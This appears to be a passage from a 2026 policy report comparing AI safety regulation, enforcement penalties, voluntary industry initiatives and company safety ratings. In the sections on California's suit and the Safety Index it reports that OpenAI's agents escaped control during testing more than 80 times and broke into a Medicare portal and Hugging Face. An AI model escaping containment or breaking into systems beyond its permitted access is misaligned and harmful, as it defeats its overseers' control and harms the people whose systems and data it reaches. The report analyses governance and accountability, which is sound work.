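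The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show their compliance another way.

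The safety and security chapter calls for a framework, a report on each model, and in most cases independent evaluation. Before going ahead with a model, the developer must decide whether its remaining risks are acceptable. The developer must also report any theft of model weights within five days, even if no one was hurt.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
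| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Action by early December 2026 | No known penalty under the act; a suit against OpenAI under other laws | None, as it isn't in force | No known fine |

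For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, equal to 600 maximum penalties in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whereas SB 53 doesn't give California the power to stop a developer's conduct.

The EU's approach also gives companies less reason to write vague frameworks. The AI Office can judge whether a developer's measures are good enough, so having followed an empty framework is a poor defence. But the public sees less, because the code has companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. Mistral signed the code, yet the Safety Index gave it an F for its safety framework and told it to publish a full one. This approach depends on the AI Office having enough experts and being willing to use its powers, and four months is too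 short to tell whether it meets either condition.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, although the allegation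 about internal policies sounds like a case for SB 53.

Those laws give a judge more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a penalty. Under nuisance law, the court can order a company to change how it operates. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. A million misled customers could in theory bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Breaches of other statutes can also count as unfair competition, so SB 53 may still matter in the case.

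The suit shows that finding out what happened is much harder than reading a published framework. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had worked constructively with the attorney general, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

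Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models under strict control. If California wins, voluntary promises will become riskier to make, even when no AI law covers them. A company that had said nothing about its test environments would be harder to sue for misleading the public, but no harder to sue for nuisance, because a nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the company promised.

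### What members of a joint initiative can lose

A joint initiative has no attorney general. It can withhold something the member wants, sue over a broken contract, or tell the public.

| Initiative | What a member has at stake | Sanction on the public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings from other members | None for withholding or misusing information |
| Coalition for Secure AI | A say over its guidance | None for ignoring the guidance |
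| Glasswing and its successor programme | Access to Anthropic's models | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | A say over shared tools | None |
| Akrites | Part in coordinated repairs | None for failing to lend engineers |
| Gold Eagle | Contact with the government about flaws | None; taking part is voluntary |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Reputation | None |

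Anthropic's programme is the exception because Anthropic controls what members joined to get. Members have no similar power over Anthropic, so if it breaks its promises to them, they can only complain or sue.

Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum could be a real penalty because the company would lose access to shared information. If all six members contributed equally, it would lose five sources of warnings, while each of the others would lose only one. But the company most worth punishing may be the one with the most advanced models and the most attacks to report, so the others would hesitate to expel it. They would also know less about a careless rival after expelling it. And if they cut it off together, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

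A contract could help if a member misuses shared information. Suppose one member reports that a new training method gave its model a dangerous ability, and another uses the report to improve its own product. The first member could sue if the agreement is legally binding, but it would have to prove that the rival didn't find the method independently. Even if the lawsuit succeeded, the rival would still know the method. When Microsoft expelled a member for leaking in 2012, it was also too late to undo the harm.

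Publicity can pressure a company to keep a promise even when no contract requires it, but only if outsiders can check whether the company did. A Forum member that doesn't share a serious jailbreak with other members therefore runs little risk of bad press.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%.

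Companies did much worse on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so the public had no way to tell whether any of the eleven had left their weights unguarded. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret, but they could let an auditor inspect their defences and publish only the conclusion.

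Companies have published twelve safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, but the frameworks scored poorly when assessed for quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying one another. Some of the criteria may suit a nuclear plant better than an AI developer whose products change every few months, but few companies set even a numerical limit on the risk they would accept.

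Companies that break a Seoul commitment have so far faced little beyond criticism. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its promises, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

The Safety Index assesses nine companies by one method, which makes its results easier to compare than the companies' own reports. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. The grade in each area is the average of the experts' judgements.

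| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of its indicators for rating companies is whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. That indicator measures agreement with the institute more than safety, but it is only one of 37, and the wide gap between the top three companies and the bottom three probably doesn't depend on it.

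A bigger limitation is that most of the index's evidence comes from what companies publish. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad testing and its work with outside testers. Within weeks of the cut-off date, OpenAI's agents had broken into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Incidents at one company don't discredit the index, but they suggest that good safety documents are weak evidence that a company can contain its AI systems.

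Direct tests such as the prompt-injection competition avoid some of this problem, because no company can improve its result by writing a better report. But an assessor would need similar access inside each company to compare how well they guard their weights or contain their internal agents, like the access METR had to some of Anthropic's private data.

### Following one's own framework while breaking a common standard

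A company can follow its own framework and still break a promise it made jointly with others. This is possible now because several companies' frameworks make an exception for when rivals are careless, and the Seoul commitments do not.

Suppose a developer releases a new model even though its safeguards fall short, using an exception in its framework that applies because a rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Outsiders could easily find out if the framework required the developer to announce the decision, as OpenAI's does. But no body could penalize the developer under the Seoul commitments, and the release would not break SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks, because the framework allows it.

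One clause in SB 53 could change that result. It requires a framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If the developer had written that it would always keep the Seoul commitments, it would have broken its own framework, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. It probably wouldn't have broken a framework saying that it "takes account of" them. Because the law requires a description but not the adoption of any particular standard, a cautious lawyer would choose the second wording.

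The EU could act whichever wording the company chose. A signatory of its code has to judge a model's remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. A rival's carelessness might still influence that judgement, but the Commission could disagree and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

An industry body such as the planned Standards Authority could handle the case if its members agreed in advance to accept its rulings. It might expel the developer or collect a fine set by contract. Punishment might not be right if the rival's model is already helping attackers, since one more model with better safeguards may add little danger. The body could let developers apply for an exception and ask independent evaluators to examine both models before it decided. That would cause some delay and need careful legal design, because the companies would be discussing a release.
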